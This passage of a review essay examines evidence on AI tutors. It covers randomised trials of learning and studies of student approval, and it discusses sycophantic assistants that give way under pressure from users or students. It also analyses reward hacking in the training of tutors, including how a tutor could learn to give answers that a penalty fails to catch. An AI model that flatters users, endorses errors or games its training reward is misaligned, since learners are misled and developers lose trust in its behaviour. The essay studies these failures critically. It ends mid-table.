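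If the two groups were alike to begin with, then by a rough calculation the AI group kept about 44 people who would have failed the check without AI. If those people solved none of the final problems, the rest of the AI group must have solved about 75 per cent, and the gap disappears. Those 44 people probably solved some, so the exclusions are unlikely to explain the whole gap, but the 17-point difference is not a trustworthy estimate.

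Liu, Christian and colleagues acknowledge the flaw and designed their second experiment to avoid it. Its 667 participants first did three easy problems without help, and the researchers excluded only those who got all three wrong or failed the attention check. This removed about 12 per cent of the AI group and 13 per cent of the group without AI. The group without AI also got a sidebar, which showed solutions they had already seen. It disappeared at the same point as the assistant, in case the change to the screen was itself disruptive.

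The gap was much smaller this time. People who had been given the assistant solved 71 per cent of the final problems and skipped 10 per cent, while the others solved 77 per cent and skipped 7 per cent. Chance could easily produce the difference in skipping (p = 0.24). The third experiment had 201 participants and used reading comprehension questions from practice materials for the SAT, an American university admissions test. Those who had been given AI solved 76 per cent of the final questions and skipped 8 per cent, while the others solved 89 per cent and skipped 1 per cent.

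A skipped problem counts as unsolved, so the solve rates reflect both ability and persistence. In the second experiment, if we count only the problems people attempted, the AI group solved about 79 per cent and the others 83 per cent. This comparison is also imperfect, because people probably skip the problems they would have got wrong.

The evidence that AI makes people give up is therefore weaker than the evidence that it lowers their scores. The reading experiment supports the claim, but the larger and better-designed fraction experiment does not clearly support it. Participants also had little reason not to skip problems, since they were paid the same however many they solved, and few of them probably cared much about fractions. A student with an exam to pass might persist longer.

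Liu, Christian and colleagues suggest that instant answers make unaided work feel slower and harder by comparison, and that people who never struggle don't find out what they can do. Both ideas are plausible, but the experiments don't test them. People may simply have been annoyed to lose a useful assistant, which is a bigger loss than losing a list of old solutions. They also took the final test straight away, so any reluctance to work alone might have worn off by the next day. If the reluctance builds up over months of daily use, as the researchers fear, these experiments would understate the harm.

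### Asking for answers and asking for hints

After the second experiment, people given the assistant reported how they had used it. The table compares their results on the final problems with those of people who had no AI. The last column shows how each group's solve rate changed from the three easy problems at the start to the three final problems.

| How people used the assistant | Number | Solved | Skipped | Change in solve rate |
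|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly to get answers | 189 | 65% | 13% | −11 points |
| For hints or clarification | 82 | 76% | 5% | +5 points |
| Not at all | 37 | 89% | 7% | +11 points |
| Had no assistant | 277 | 77% | 7% | +1 point |

People chose how to use the assistant, so the groups may have differed from the start. Comparing them therefore doesn't establish that answers do harm and hints don't. Their results on the first three problems were not significantly different, but three easy problems measure skill only roughly and motivation even less well.

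The difficulty is clearest among the people who ignored the assistant, who solved 89 per cent of the final problems, compared with 77 per cent for people who had no assistant. The assistant is unlikely to have improved their fractions, because they never used it. They were probably more skilled or more determined from the start, in ways that the first three problems did not measure.

Random assignment allows a rough estimate of the harm to people who asked for answers. If the assistant made no difference to anyone else, the 6-point gap between the full groups came entirely from the 61 per cent who asked for answers, and they lost about 10 points each on average. That assumption is reasonable for people who ignored the assistant but less certain for those who asked it for hints.

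A firmer answer would require researchers to randomly assign students to get either hints or answers. The Turkish experiment came close to this, and its results suggest the same conclusion.

### Other study displaced

A tutor can also change what students do when they aren't using it. In the chess trial, students who could ask for the best move played fewer training games. An experiment at the University of Maryland seemed to show a much larger effect of this kind over a full term.

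The university had built an AI study assistant, and its provost wanted Jing Liu, who also led the Goblins study, to evaluate it before all 40,000 students got access. Barshay reports that in autumn 2025, Liu randomly assigned 15 of 30 professors to add it to their courses. The assistant ran on GPT-4o and drew on course materials the professors selected.

*The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues (October 2026), reports on 2,379 students. When some sections of a course were taught by professors with the assistant and others by professors without it, students with access got final grades 0.37 standard deviations lower. They were also active on the course website on fewer days, and their participation in online discussions, assignments and quizzes was 0.90 standard deviations lower. The estimated loss in grades was more than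 twice as large for students who were the first in their families to attend university.

Across all the courses, including those matched only with similar ones, grades fell by 0.29 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant at the usual threshold. The abstract of another version, *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, gives only the larger figure.

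### What thirty professors can show

The number of students makes the Maryland trial look more precise than it is. The trial assigned the assistant to professors at random, and each professor's students share the same teaching, assignments and marking. If a few strict markers were assigned to the group with the assistant, hundreds of students would get lower grades for reasons unrelated to AI.

Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of students by a "design effect":

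design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the average number of students per professor, about 79, and ρ is the share of the variation in grades that comes from differences between professors. If ρ were 0.1, the design effect would be about 8.8, and the 2,379 students would provide about as much information as 270 individually randomised students. The comparison within identical courses uses only some of the professors, so it provides even less. Randomising professors gives an unbiased comparison on average over many trials, but in a single trial with 15 professors per group, the groups can easily be unbalanced by chance.

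Matching professors who teach the same course removes differences between subjects but not between the professors themselves, who may set different numbers of quizzes. Students whose professor set fewer quizzes would have less recorded participation even if they worked just as hard.

Few students used the assistant, which is also a problem. In *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, Bartanen (2026), an education professor, points out that only about 15 per cent of the students with access ever tried it, and about 40 per cent of those had just one session. In most courses, students hardly used it. Bartanen argues that a tool used so rarely should have had an effect close to zero, and that the large negative results "lack face validity".

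Arithmetic supports him. If the assistant harmed only the students who used it, and they were 15 per cent of the class, their scores would have had to fall by about 2.5 standard deviations to lower the class average by 0.37 standard deviations. That would take a student from the middle of the class to the bottom 1 per cent, often after a single session.

If the effect is real, most of it must have reached students some other way. The official assistant might have made them feel freer to use ChatGPT for their assignments, or professors might have offered less help because they assumed the assistant would provide it. Liu, Sweet and colleagues say that readers should interpret the results in light of the other AI tools available to students. They also found that users of the assistant were more likely than non-users in the same classes to report asking their professors fewer questions. But students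 chose whether to use the assistant, so this comparison can't show that it replaced questions to professors.

Bartanen also objects to calling the assistant a tutor. Its default setting gave direct answers, and only two professors ended the term with the setting that guides students towards an answer. About 74 per cent of requests sought information, explanations or solutions, and fewer than 1 per cent asked for feedback on a student's own work. The trial is a reason not to expect higher grades from adding a chatbot to a course, but it is weak evidence that AI tutoring lowers them.

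### Two years of homework in China

Students can use AI to finish their homework sooner and spend the evening on something else. A laboratory session of fixed length can't show the effect of this, but school records can. *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) used data on 26,811 Chinese students in grades 7 to 12. Starting to use AI raised homework scores by 18 per cent and cut homework time by 30 per cent, according to Fortune (2026). Within six months, monthly exam scores had fallen by 20 per cent. Scores on high school and university entrance exams fell by 18 to 24 per cent, and the losses were greatest after two years.

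About 80 per cent of the students took up AI between 2023 and 2025. *The Penalty Students Pay for Using AI* (Riley, 2026) reports that after five months about half of these students had AI do all their homework. The researchers inferred this from homework completed exceptionally fast and with high scores. Students who used AI but spent about as long on their homework as non-users lost little.

This pattern suggests that the tutor does harm by replacing the practice students would have got from homework. The pattern can be explained without assuming that AI makes an hour of real practice less useful. Lost practice would also explain why the losses grow over time, since a student who skips the basics in one term will have trouble with whatever depends on them in the next.

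Riley's claim that AI use "caused significant learning loss" is too strong, because the students chose whether and when to start using AI. A fourteen-year-old who has lost interest in school might start copying homework and also stop revising for exams, and her marks would fall even if AI had no effect on them. Students who kept up their homework time may have been more conscientious all along. By 2025, students who had never used AI were also an unusual minority, so they are a doubtful guide to how everyone else would have done without it.

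The study still deserves weight because it covers real homework, real exams and a much longer period than any of the trials. It also makes sense that students learn less from homework they copy. But it is much more certain that there was a loss than how large it was.

### Trials that found gains

Some randomised trials have found that people do better on their own after using AI. In spring 2025, Contractor and Reyes gave 211 students at Middlebury College up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. They let a randomly chosen half use any AI tool, and gave them a ChatGPT account with no special instructions to act as a tutor. About 70 per cent of that half used AI.

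Students who had been allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points (0.28 standard deviations) higher than the others on a test taken without it immediately afterwards. A week later, they were still 3.9 points (0.21 standard deviations) ahead on a new test. Graders also rated the essays they wrote that week, again without AI, 0.24 standard deviations higher.

Contractor and Reyes attribute the gain partly to how students spent their time. Both groups worked for about the same amount of time, but students with AI spent less of it writing and more reading and looking things up. This is also displacement, but here it seems to have helped. The result also depends on students staying in the room. At home, a student who finished her essay with AI in ten minutes might have stopped working.

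The lasting gain is 3.9 points, or about four-tenths of a question on a ten-question test. An earlier version by Contractor and Reyes put it at 5.1 points, so the exact figure depends on the analysis. Their evidence about how students used AI is weaker. In the newer version, the essays of students who had AI write for them lost their advantage a week later, but these students were only 9 per cent of AI users, or about seven people, compared with 32 per cent in the earlier version. The two analyses classify the conversations differently, and the newer one has a category for students who used AI in both ways.

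Students in this experiment expected AI to raise their scores, and those who had used it estimated the effect about right. The Turkish students, whose exam scores did not benefit, did not notice any harm. Students may therefore expect AI to help whether or not it does.

A much larger trial tested AI over whole university courses. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) covered 55 classes with 7,200 students in total, mostly in applied subjects such as statistics and data analysis. Each instructor designed AI tools for their own class, with technical help from the researchers. Some built practice tutors, and others built simulated clients for students to interview. The researchers randomly chose which classes would use the tools immediately and which would wait a term.

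Exam scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations with each class weighted equally and by 0.32 with each student weighted equally. Most of the exams were supervised, on paper and without AI. The margins of error are wide, and the class-level effect could be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.51. Recorded engagement hardly changed, and the margin of error rules out an average fall close to the one in Maryland, although the classes measured engagement differently.

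Like the Maryland trial, this one randomised a fairly small number of classes. It accounted better for differences between instructors by comparing each class's results with those from earlier years, so an instructor who had always marked strictly would not distort the outcome. But instructors who spend weeks designing a tool may also think harder about their teaching and explain the material better, and the trial can't separate the effect of the AI from that of the extra attention. It also excluded some classes after randomisation because their teaching or exams had changed.

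Other trials have found no effect. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of GenAI Tutors on Student Learning* reports no significant difference in performance on a marketing course between students with an AI tutor and those with ordinary teaching. Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026), in *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, reviewed more than 800 papers on AI in schools and found only 20 with strong evidence of cause and effect. In those 20, students usually did better while they had AI, but results were mixed once they had to work without it.

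Contractor and Reyes compared their results with 22 estimates from 13 other randomised experiments. Those estimates averaged a gain of 0.18 standard deviations, so it is hard to argue that AI assistance harms learning in general. But the tools differed widely, which makes the average a poor guide to any one of them. Losses tended to occur when AI could do the practice for students, and gains when it coached them.

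Li and colleagues credit their result to letting instructors design the tools instead of imposing one on them. Yet professors in Maryland also had some control, since they chose the course materials and could have switched on the guiding mode. A bigger difference may be that most instructors in the 19-university trial made students attempt a problem and explain their reasoning before seeing an answer, while nearly all of those in Maryland left the assistant on its default setting. The larger trial had too few classes to show whether that requirement was what helped.

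## Does approval show that the tutor helped?

The Turkish students who practised with the plain chatbot did worse in the exam than students without AI, but they did not think they had learned less. A school that relied on their opinion would have kept the chatbot. Companies routinely rely on such opinions, and a high rating suggests that people will come back. Universities ask students to rate their teachers, so they have argued for decades about whether a high rating also shows that students learned something.

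### Felt and actual learning

*Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues, 2019) compared two ways of teaching the same material to 149 students on introductory physics courses at Harvard. In the twelfth week of term, the researchers randomly split each course's students between two rooms for two lessons, one on static equilibrium and one on fluids. In the passive lessons, an experienced lecturer solved the example problems on a handout while students filled in the answers. In the active lessons, students first tried each problem in small groups, and the instructor then gave them the same full solution. Every student had one lesson of each kind, and each of the two instructors taught both ways.

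At the end of each lesson, students rated statements such as "I feel like I learned a great deal from this class" and then took a 12-question test. They scored 0.46 standard deviations higher after the active lessons than after the lectures, but rated their learning 0.56 standard deviations lower. They also said they would prefer to have all their physics courses taught like the lecture. The instructors had not seen the test, and its author had not seen the lesson materials, so nobody could have taught to the test.

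Deslauriers and colleagues think students mistook the effort of the active lessons for a sign that they were learning badly, while a fluent lecture made the material seem easy. This result is important for tutors because the survey asked about learning, not enjoyment, and students still gave the less effective lesson a higher rating. The experiment covered only two lessons, though, and the researchers accept that students can come to see the value of active classes over a semester.

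More experienced students may be better at judging their own learning. In *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, a similar randomised trial, students felt they had learned more in the active session. The researchers suggest that the students' degrees and year of medical school may have made them better judges, although the different subject could also explain the result.

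How a teacher runs the class may also affect students' approval. *Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction* reports that 67.5 per cent of students in classes with a lot of group activity felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 77 per cent in classes with little. It links this difference to how instructors guided the work. If guidance does make a difference, a tutor that makes students struggle might lose less approval by explaining why. Deslauriers and McCarty, in *Are students learning as much as they think they are*, advise teachers to tell students that cognitive struggle is a sign of deep learning.

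### Student ratings of teachers

A single experiment can't show whether ratings usually track learning. The best evidence comes from large university courses whose sections have different instructors but the same final exam. If students learn more from the instructors they rate highly, sections with higher average ratings should also have higher average exam scores.

For many years, researchers thought that students' ratings of an instructor showed how much the students had learned. Peter Cohen's 1981 meta-analysis, *Student Ratings of Instruction and Student Achievement*, combined data from 68 courses and found an average correlation of 0.43 between ratings of the instructor and exam scores. Universities have cited it ever since as proof that ratings measure good teaching.

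Uttl, White and Wong Gonzalez (2017), in *Meta-analysis of faculty's teaching effectiveness*, traced this result to small studies. A correlation has to reach about 0.88 to be statistically significant in a study of five sections, but only 0.20 in a study of 100. If journals prefer significant results, the small studies they publish will mostly report very high correlations. Results from small studies also vary widely by chance. Two psychology studies from 1953, with five sections each, found correlations of about 0.9 and −0.8.

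When Uttl and colleagues adjusted Cohen's data for this problem, the correlation fell from 0.43 to 0.27. In their own meta-analysis, which added newer studies, they found no significant correlation between ratings and learning. They suggest that institutions focused on learning may want to stop using ratings to measure how well people teach.

The lack of a significant correlation doesn't prove that ratings contain no information. Universities can rarely assign students to sections at random, so a good teacher with weak students may get high ratings and low exam scores. But even the original correlation of 0.43 would have made ratings a poor guide to any one teacher, because they would account for only about 18 per cent of the variation in exam scores between sections.

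Uttl's finding is less alarming for developers than the Harvard one. If ratings are unrelated to learning, a company that picks the better-liked of two tutors does no better than choosing at random. In the Harvard experiment, ratings would have led it to choose the worse option. Ratings are most likely to mislead in this way when the better tutor makes students work harder, as many methods that improve learning do.

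### Accuracy and approval in the same assistant

Ratings can also go wrong when an assistant disagrees with the person rating it. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) used GPT-5.4-mini to create four versions of an assistant. The default version had no special instructions. They told the objective version to put accuracy before agreement, to keep its position unless the user gave it a good reason to change, and to be direct but respectful. A mildly sycophantic version affirmed the user before raising any concerns, and a strongly sycophantic one never said that the user was wrong.

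The four versions did about equally well on ordinary knowledge questions but differed greatly on a second set, in which a simulated user repeatedly challenged the assistant's answer and argued for another. In a separate experiment, people used one of the versions to get feedback on their emails, and a language model graded their first and final drafts from 0 to 5.

| Version | Accuracy without pressure | Accuracy under pressure | Average improvement in emails |
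|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 53.0% | 81.9% | 0.34 |
| Default | 54.3% | 59.6% | 0.29 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 53.6% | 44.7% | 0.32 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 53.6% | 8.7% | 0.24 |

To measure approval, Naveed and Fain had 200 people in the United States talk with a randomly assigned version about three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard. On a five-point scale, people gave the objective version an average of 3.66 for treating their views respectfully and the strongly sycophantic version 4.47. Satisfaction averaged 3.76 with the objective version and 4.41 with the default. People also trusted the objective version less than the default, although the objective version was much more reliable under pressure.

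They couldn't have noticed its reliability, because the policy questions had no correct answers. Naveed and Fain point out that because they measured accuracy and approval in different tasks, the study can't show that people prefer an assistant that gets things wrong. It also can't show that people disliked the disagreement itself. The objective version had instructions to skip unnecessary praise and keep its answers short, so some people may just have found it curt. An assistant that disagreed more warmly might have received better ratings.

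Other results make approval look less dangerous. Neither sycophantic version got significantly higher ratings than the default. One reason may be that the default was already agreeable, siding with the user's stated view 71.7 per cent of the time on a set of questions about language research, where a neutral assistant would do so about half the time. Satisfaction was also already 4.41 out of 5, which left little room for improvement. If these ratings are typical, a developer who followed them would make an objective assistant more agreeable but would have little reason to make the default one more so.

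The emails also don't show that people's preferences made their writing worse. After Naveed and Fain adjusted for the quality of the first drafts, the average final scores for the other three versions were all within 0.05 points of the default's. People who got feedback from the objective version added about 15 words to their drafts, compared with about 7 for the mildly sycophantic version, but their emails ended up no better.

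The tasks were fairly easy, however. People wrote to a shop that had sent the wrong headphones and to a property manager about noisy neighbours, and 64 per cent described their English as advanced. They also had the assistant's feedback while they revised, so the scores don't show whether anybody became a better writer. Someone who prefers pleasant feedback on a complaint about headphones probably loses nothing by it, but a student who submits a flawed proof has more to lose if the assistant backs down when she insists the proof is right.

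### Ratings of real conversations

People may rate an assistant differently when they ask about their own lives. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied real conversations with Claude for signs that its help might disempower people. They define a person as disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't really her own, or her actions don't fit her values.

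A transcript seldom reveals a person's values, so Sharma and colleagues measured the potential for disempowerment rather than disempowerment itself. They had a language model rate three kinds of risk in each conversation, from none to severe. The first is that the assistant distorts the user's view of reality, perhaps by agreeing that her colleagues are plotting against her. The second is that she lets it make her moral judgements, and the third is that she lets it make personal decisions and write personal messages for her.

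Severe risks were rare in a sample of 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. The most common, distortion of reality, appeared in about one conversation in 1,300. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in roughly 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but fewer than 1 per cent of those about software.

To study approval, the researchers used more than 500,000 other conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds got a higher share of thumbs-ups than the average conversation. This was true in every topic they examined.

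The pattern changed when a transcript contained signs of actual harm. Some people had sent a partner or relative a message Claude had drafted, then returned to say things like "it wasn't me". Conversations in which people seemed to have acted or judged against their own values got fewer thumbs-ups than average. But people who had adopted false beliefs, and in some cases acted on them, still gave more thumbs-ups than average. They thought Claude had helped them see the truth, so they had no reason to complain.

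The drop in ratings after harmful actions is partly a product of the method. The researchers often identified these cases by the user's expressions of regret, and people who say they regret following advice are unlikely to rate it highly. The researchers would not have counted someone who sent a message, lost a friend over it and never told Claude.

The higher ratings for risky conversations are also hard to interpret. Each rating applies to a whole conversation, so it doesn't show which reply the user liked or how they would have rated a different one. A woman who asks for a message to end a relationship may approve because the message is well written, but she might have been happier if the AI had first asked what she wanted to say. Anthropic acknowledges that people who leave ratings may not be typical users and are more likely to rate especially good or bad conversations.

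The grading was also imprecise. The language model's grade was within one level of a human's more than 95 per cent of the time, but the scale has only four levels, so a conversation graded moderate might have been mild. A conversation can also carry a risk of disempowerment without harming the user. Some people want an assistant to decide things for them, and Sharma and colleagues accept that the high ratings could reflect a lasting wish to defer to it.

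The study is therefore weak evidence that people like being disempowered, but better evidence that they don't rate an assistant lower when there is a risk of it. A company that relied on poor ratings to find these conversations would miss most of them.

### Tutors that give way to students

Some students press a tutor to agree with them and don't want to be corrected. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) introduces EduFrameTrap, a benchmark that tests how tutors respond to this pressure. It uses 360 misconceptions from mathematics, physics, economics, chemistry, biology and computer science. In each short dialogue, a simulated student states a misconception, the tutor replies, the student pushes back, and the tutor replies again.

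The student pushes back by citing an authority ("my notes say I'm right"), pleading for reassurance ("please don't tell me I'm wrong"), or defending her mistake with an advanced idea that doesn't apply. For example, a beginner in algebra who thinks that (a + b)² equals a² + b² might say that this is true in a number system where 1 + 1 = 0. It is, but her homework doesn't use that system. The benchmark also varies how confident she sounds, so each misconception produces nine dialogues.

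Kasneci and Kasneci tested GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 252 of the misconceptions. They counted a failure when the tutor's second reply endorsed the misconception or substantially blurred the correction.

| How the student pushed back | GPT-5.2 failed | Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed |
|---|---|---|
| Cited an authority | 16.8% | 15.3% |
| Pleaded for reassurance | 18.1% | 8.9% |
| Used an advanced idea that didn't apply | 7.7% | 17.9% |

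Both models failed about 14 per cent of the time, but under different kinds of pressure. A developer who saw only the overall rate would not know whether to train a tutor to handle upset students or to recognise irrelevant jargon. More confident students didn't generally get their way more often. Claude failed most, at 27 per cent, when a student who sounded unsure brought in an advanced idea.

Both models are about a year old, so the rates are a poor guide to current tutors. Kasneci and Kasneci also graded only the second reply, so we can't tell how often the tutors would have accepted the misconception without pressure.

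The grading shows how hard this kind of failure is to recognise. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also judged the replies, and they disagreed about 14.1 per cent of GPT-5.2's and 9.3 per cent of Claude's. GPT-5.2 found no failures among its own replies, but it also missed most of Claude's, so favouritism can't be the whole explanation.

Kasneci and Kasneci reviewed all 530 disagreements themselves and classified 520 of them as failures. They also checked a sample of replies on which the judges had agreed, and reclassified as failures 10 of the 98 that both judges had passed. If that sample is representative, the true failure rate by their standard is about 23 per cent rather than 14, although 98 replies are too few for a precise estimate. Their standard is also open to dispute, because they had designed the benchmark and were arguing that this behaviour is a safety risk. Teachers with no stake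 in the result might have been more lenient.

Teachers might object that softening a correction is often good teaching. A student who pleads not to be told she is wrong may be close to giving up, and research has found that feedback sometimes makes performance worse. Kasneci and Kasneci agree that tutors have to balance accuracy against a student's feelings. They count a response as sycophantic only if the tutor, after pressure to agree, endorses or substantially blurs a misconception it should correct. A response can be warm, cautious or deferential without meeting that definition.

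That distinction is reasonable in principle. The polite version of Tactical Iraqi told learners that a question was usually hard and still corrected them. But the judges disagreed most about replies that mixed reassurance with correction, which are the replies the distinction has to be applied to. The benchmark also ends after the second reply, so a tutor that first calms a student and returns to the mistake two messages later gets no credit for doing so. Kasneci and Kasneci did not measure learning, so some of the replies they failed might have done students no harm.

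The benchmark didn't collect ratings from students either. Still, a student who has asked a tutor not to tell her she is wrong will probably be happier if it complies. She can't rate it lower for endorsing her mistake, because she doesn't know she has made one.

### What a thumbs-up is worth

A thumbs-up can be treated as evidence that a lesson helped, much as knowledge tracing treats a right answer as evidence that a student has learned a skill. The strength of that evidence depends on how often students also approve of lessons that don't help. Suppose that 80 per cent of lessons help, and that students give a thumbs-up to 90 per cent of those. If they also give one to 60 per cent of the lessons that don't help, a thumbs-up raises the probability that a lesson helped from 0.80 to 0.86. If they approve of both kinds equally often, the probability stays at 0.80. If the unhelpful lessons are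 easier and more pleasant, and 95 per cent of them get a thumbs-up, then a thumbs-up lowers the probability from 0.80 to 0.79.

Approval is therefore most informative about things a student can judge at the time. She knows whether an explanation used words she didn't understand, whether a hint came too late and whether the tutor was rude. If she asked for help with a program, she can see whether it now runs. Developers can use these ratings to find what to fix, and a sudden fall in them is worth investigating even if nobody knows what it means for learning.

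Approval is least reliable when a student can't tell whether an answer is correct, or when the better lesson feels worse. Both are common in tutoring, because students who could judge the answers would have less need of a tutor. Approval and learning can still go together. In the later Harvard trial, students felt more engaged with the AI tutor than in class and also learned more, but the researchers needed tests to know that they had learned more.

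Asking for a rating later helps if the person has found out by then how things went. Users who regretted sending a message that Claude had written rated the conversation poorly, while those who still held false beliefs did not. Cohen likewise found that ratings of full-time teachers tracked achievement more closely when students already knew their final grades. But that result came from the same mostly small studies that gave Cohen the wrong overall correlation, and students may have rated teachers highly because they got good grades. Even a student who knows her grade doesn't know what she would have got with a different tutor, so she might approve of a tutor who helped her get a B when another would have helped her get an A.

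Asking students "Did you learn?" instead of "Did you like it?" seems to make little difference. The Harvard students' answers to four questions about their lesson were highly correlated, which suggests that a general impression influenced all of them. Allen and Baughman (2016), in *Active Learning in Research Methods Classes Is Associated with Higher Knowledge*, found that students did better on knowledge and confidence after a hands-on workshop than after a conventional one, but did not rate it more highly. Only 39 students completed the questionnaire, so the study could easily have missed a modest difference in ratings.

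Students' written comments may be more informative than their ratings. *Transforming a Large-Enrollment Neuroscience Course With Active Learning* reports that students rated the lecture and active versions of a course nearly the same, even on whether they had gained a deeper understanding. The researchers used AI-based text analysis to look for differences that did not show up in the ratings. A teacher can at least learn from comments what students did and where they got stuck, though a student who wrongly thinks she understands will write that she does.

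Asking people what they would choose next time may work better than asking how satisfied they are. The chess students pressed the answer button more and more, but when asked about future training, they most often chose "no tips". That question may have made them think about their goal instead of the game in front of them.

A developer can also check students' predictions about their own learning. At the end of a lesson, the tutor could ask the student how likely she is to solve a similar problem alone next week, and then give her one when the week is up. A student who keeps saying 90 per cent and failing is overrating what she learned, and her praise for the lessons deserves less weight. The problem would take her a few minutes, and her answer to it would be better evidence of whether the lesson had worked than any rating she gave.

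## What should a tutor be trained to maximise?

Designers used to write a tutoring system's teaching policy as a set of rules. Developers can now have the software learn its policy instead. They score how each lesson went, and a training program adjusts the tutor so that it does more of whatever scored well. Researchers call this method reinforcement learning and the score a reward. The Harvard students rated the less effective lesson more highly, so training on students' approval, the easiest reward to collect, can produce a worse tutor.

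### How software learns to teach

The tutor's state is the information it uses to choose an action, such as its estimates of a student's skills. Its possible actions include giving a hint or setting a harder problem. A policy assigns an action to each state, and training searches for the policy that earns the most total reward. The reward serves the same purpose as the utilities in DT Tutor, so whoever chooses it decides what counts as good teaching.

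In a 2019 review of learned teaching policies, Shayan Doroudi, Vincent Aleven and Emma Brunskill describe a German vocabulary program that the psychologist Richard Atkinson tested in 1972. The program aimed to maximise the number of words students would still know on a later test, and it treated each word as unlearned, temporarily learned or permanently learned. Students who studied the words it chose did 108 per cent better than students who got words at random, compared with 53 per cent better for students who chose their own words.

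Few tutors since have aimed at a later test, because it makes training much harder. If a student gets a useful hint on Monday and takes a test three weeks later, she will have had dozens of other hints in between, as well as lessons and homework. Her one score reflects all of them, so the training program needs records from a great many students to tell which hints helped.

Developers often make training easier by discounting rewards that arrive late, and this can change which action looks best. Suppose that showing a student the answer earns the tutor 1 point now for a correct step and 0.2 points for the test in three weeks, while giving a hint earns 0.6 now and 0.7 for the test. The hint has the higher total, 1.3 against 1.2. But if the developer discounts rewards by 2 per cent a day, the test points count for only 65 per cent of their value, and showing the answer scores higher, 1.13 against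 1.06.

Another way to avoid the wait is to reward something the software can measure immediately. In a project from 2000 that the review describes, researchers trained a tutor to reduce the time students spent on each problem, and it did. A tutor can do that by teaching well, but also by choosing quick problems that teach very little. The usual mastery rule, under which a tutor keeps setting problems until its estimate passes 0.95, in effect rewards the tutor for each high estimate rather than for each skill the student has learned.

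### Learned policies with real students

Doroudi, Aleven and Brunskill found 41 experiments that compared a learned policy for choosing activities with some other way of choosing them. A learned policy did significantly better than every alternative in 21 of these experiments and significantly worse in only one.

The results depended heavily on the subject. Learned policies won in 11 of 14 experiments on vocabulary and other sets of separate facts, but never clearly won where topics build on each other, as in fractions. The reviewers suggest this is partly because psychologists have good theories of how people forget separate facts, and researchers built those theories into their models. There is no comparable theory of the best order for teaching topics in fractions.

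Many of the favourable results also came from weak comparisons. Of 24 experiments that favoured a learned policy, at least for some students, 17 compared it only with random choices or with other learned policies that nobody had shown to work. Teachers don't choose problems at random, so these results don't show that the software would improve on an ordinary lesson plan. Only three of the 15 classroom experiments found a clear advantage for the learned policy.

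Researchers usually test a policy in a simulation before trying it on students, using a model of learning fitted to earlier students' records. Several policies that looked good in simulations with a single model made no difference to students. This isn't surprising, because a program that searches thousands of policies for the highest simulated score will tend to find one that benefits from the model's mistakes.

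The same thing happened to the reviewers with a fractions tutor, even though they used several models. Their policy gave students the quickest problems first and skipped any whose skills the student seemed to have mastered. The models predicted that it would raise scores on a 16-point test by 0.31 to 2.23 points. In an experiment with 220 students in grades 4 and 5, those with the new policy averaged 7.97 and the others 8.12.

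The models all predicted that a problem would take about as long as it had taken earlier students. But the problems those students solved quickly had usually come after a lot of practice, which is probably why they took so little time. Pupils who got the same problems at the start took much longer. The pupils were also quite different from the earlier students, and the models did not adjust enough for that.

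### When the reward favours the wrong tutor

A policy can also fail because the reward measures the wrong thing. It may then learn to raise the reward without serving the goal the reward stands for, which is called reward hacking. This can happen without intent, because training strengthens any behaviour that scores well.

Suppose a developer is choosing between two tutors, one that gives answers and one that gives hints. On a scale from 0 to 1, the answer-giver scores 0.9 on approval and 0.2 on learning, and the hint-giver scores 0.7 and 0.6. The reward combines the two measures, with a weight w on approval:

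reward = w × approval + (1 − w) × learning

This comes to 0.2 + 0.7w for the answer-giver and 0.6 + 0.1w for the hint-giver. The two are equal when w is two-thirds, and above that the answer-giver scores higher. A developer who cares mostly about learning can therefore include some approval in the reward and still get the better tutor.

That is true only if the developer measures learning properly. Suppose she measures it by how many problems students get right during the lesson. Students who can see the answers get most problems right, so the answer-giver's score for "learning" rises from 0.2 to 0.8, while the hint-giver's stays at 0.6.

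| Weight on approval | Hint-giver | Answer-giver, real learning | Answer-giver, success in the lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **0.60** | 0.20 | **0.80** |
| 0.5 | **0.65** | 0.55 | **0.85** |
| 0.8 | 0.68 | **0.76** | **0.88** |
| 1 | 0.70 | **0.90** | **0.90** |

The answer-giver now wins by 0.2 at every weight, so the developer can't fix the problem by giving approval less weight. She could subtract a penalty whenever a tutor gives an answer away. A penalty of more than 0.2 would be enough if she caught every case. If she caught only half of them, the penalty would have to be more than 0.4, and training would favour ways of giving answers that she doesn't catch.

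### Training language models to tutor

*LearnLM* (2024) explains that an earlier version of Google's tutor, LearnLM, learned by imitating example conversations, and that its developers then added reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people compare replies, a separate "reward model" learns to predict which ones they will prefer, and the tutor trains to score well with the reward model. The developers concentrated on how well LearnLM follows instructions about teaching, which are often subtle, and it is often hard to verify whether a reply follows them.

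People can tell from a reply whether it looks like good teaching, but not what a student will remember next week. The later trial of LearnLM on Eedi tested the finished tutor and did not provide the reward used to train it.

In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025) tried to reward the result of the teaching. They trained a small language model to tutor another model playing a student with a maths problem. After each conversation, the simulated student tried the problem several times, and the reward was the share of attempts it got right. Other models judged whether the tutor had given away the solution and whether it had been helpful. If any judgement was unfavourable, the reward fell by a penalty, λ.

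The table shows the results on 500 new problems. The middle column is the rise in the simulated student's success rate, in percentage points.

| Tutor | Rise in success | Conversations that gave away the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
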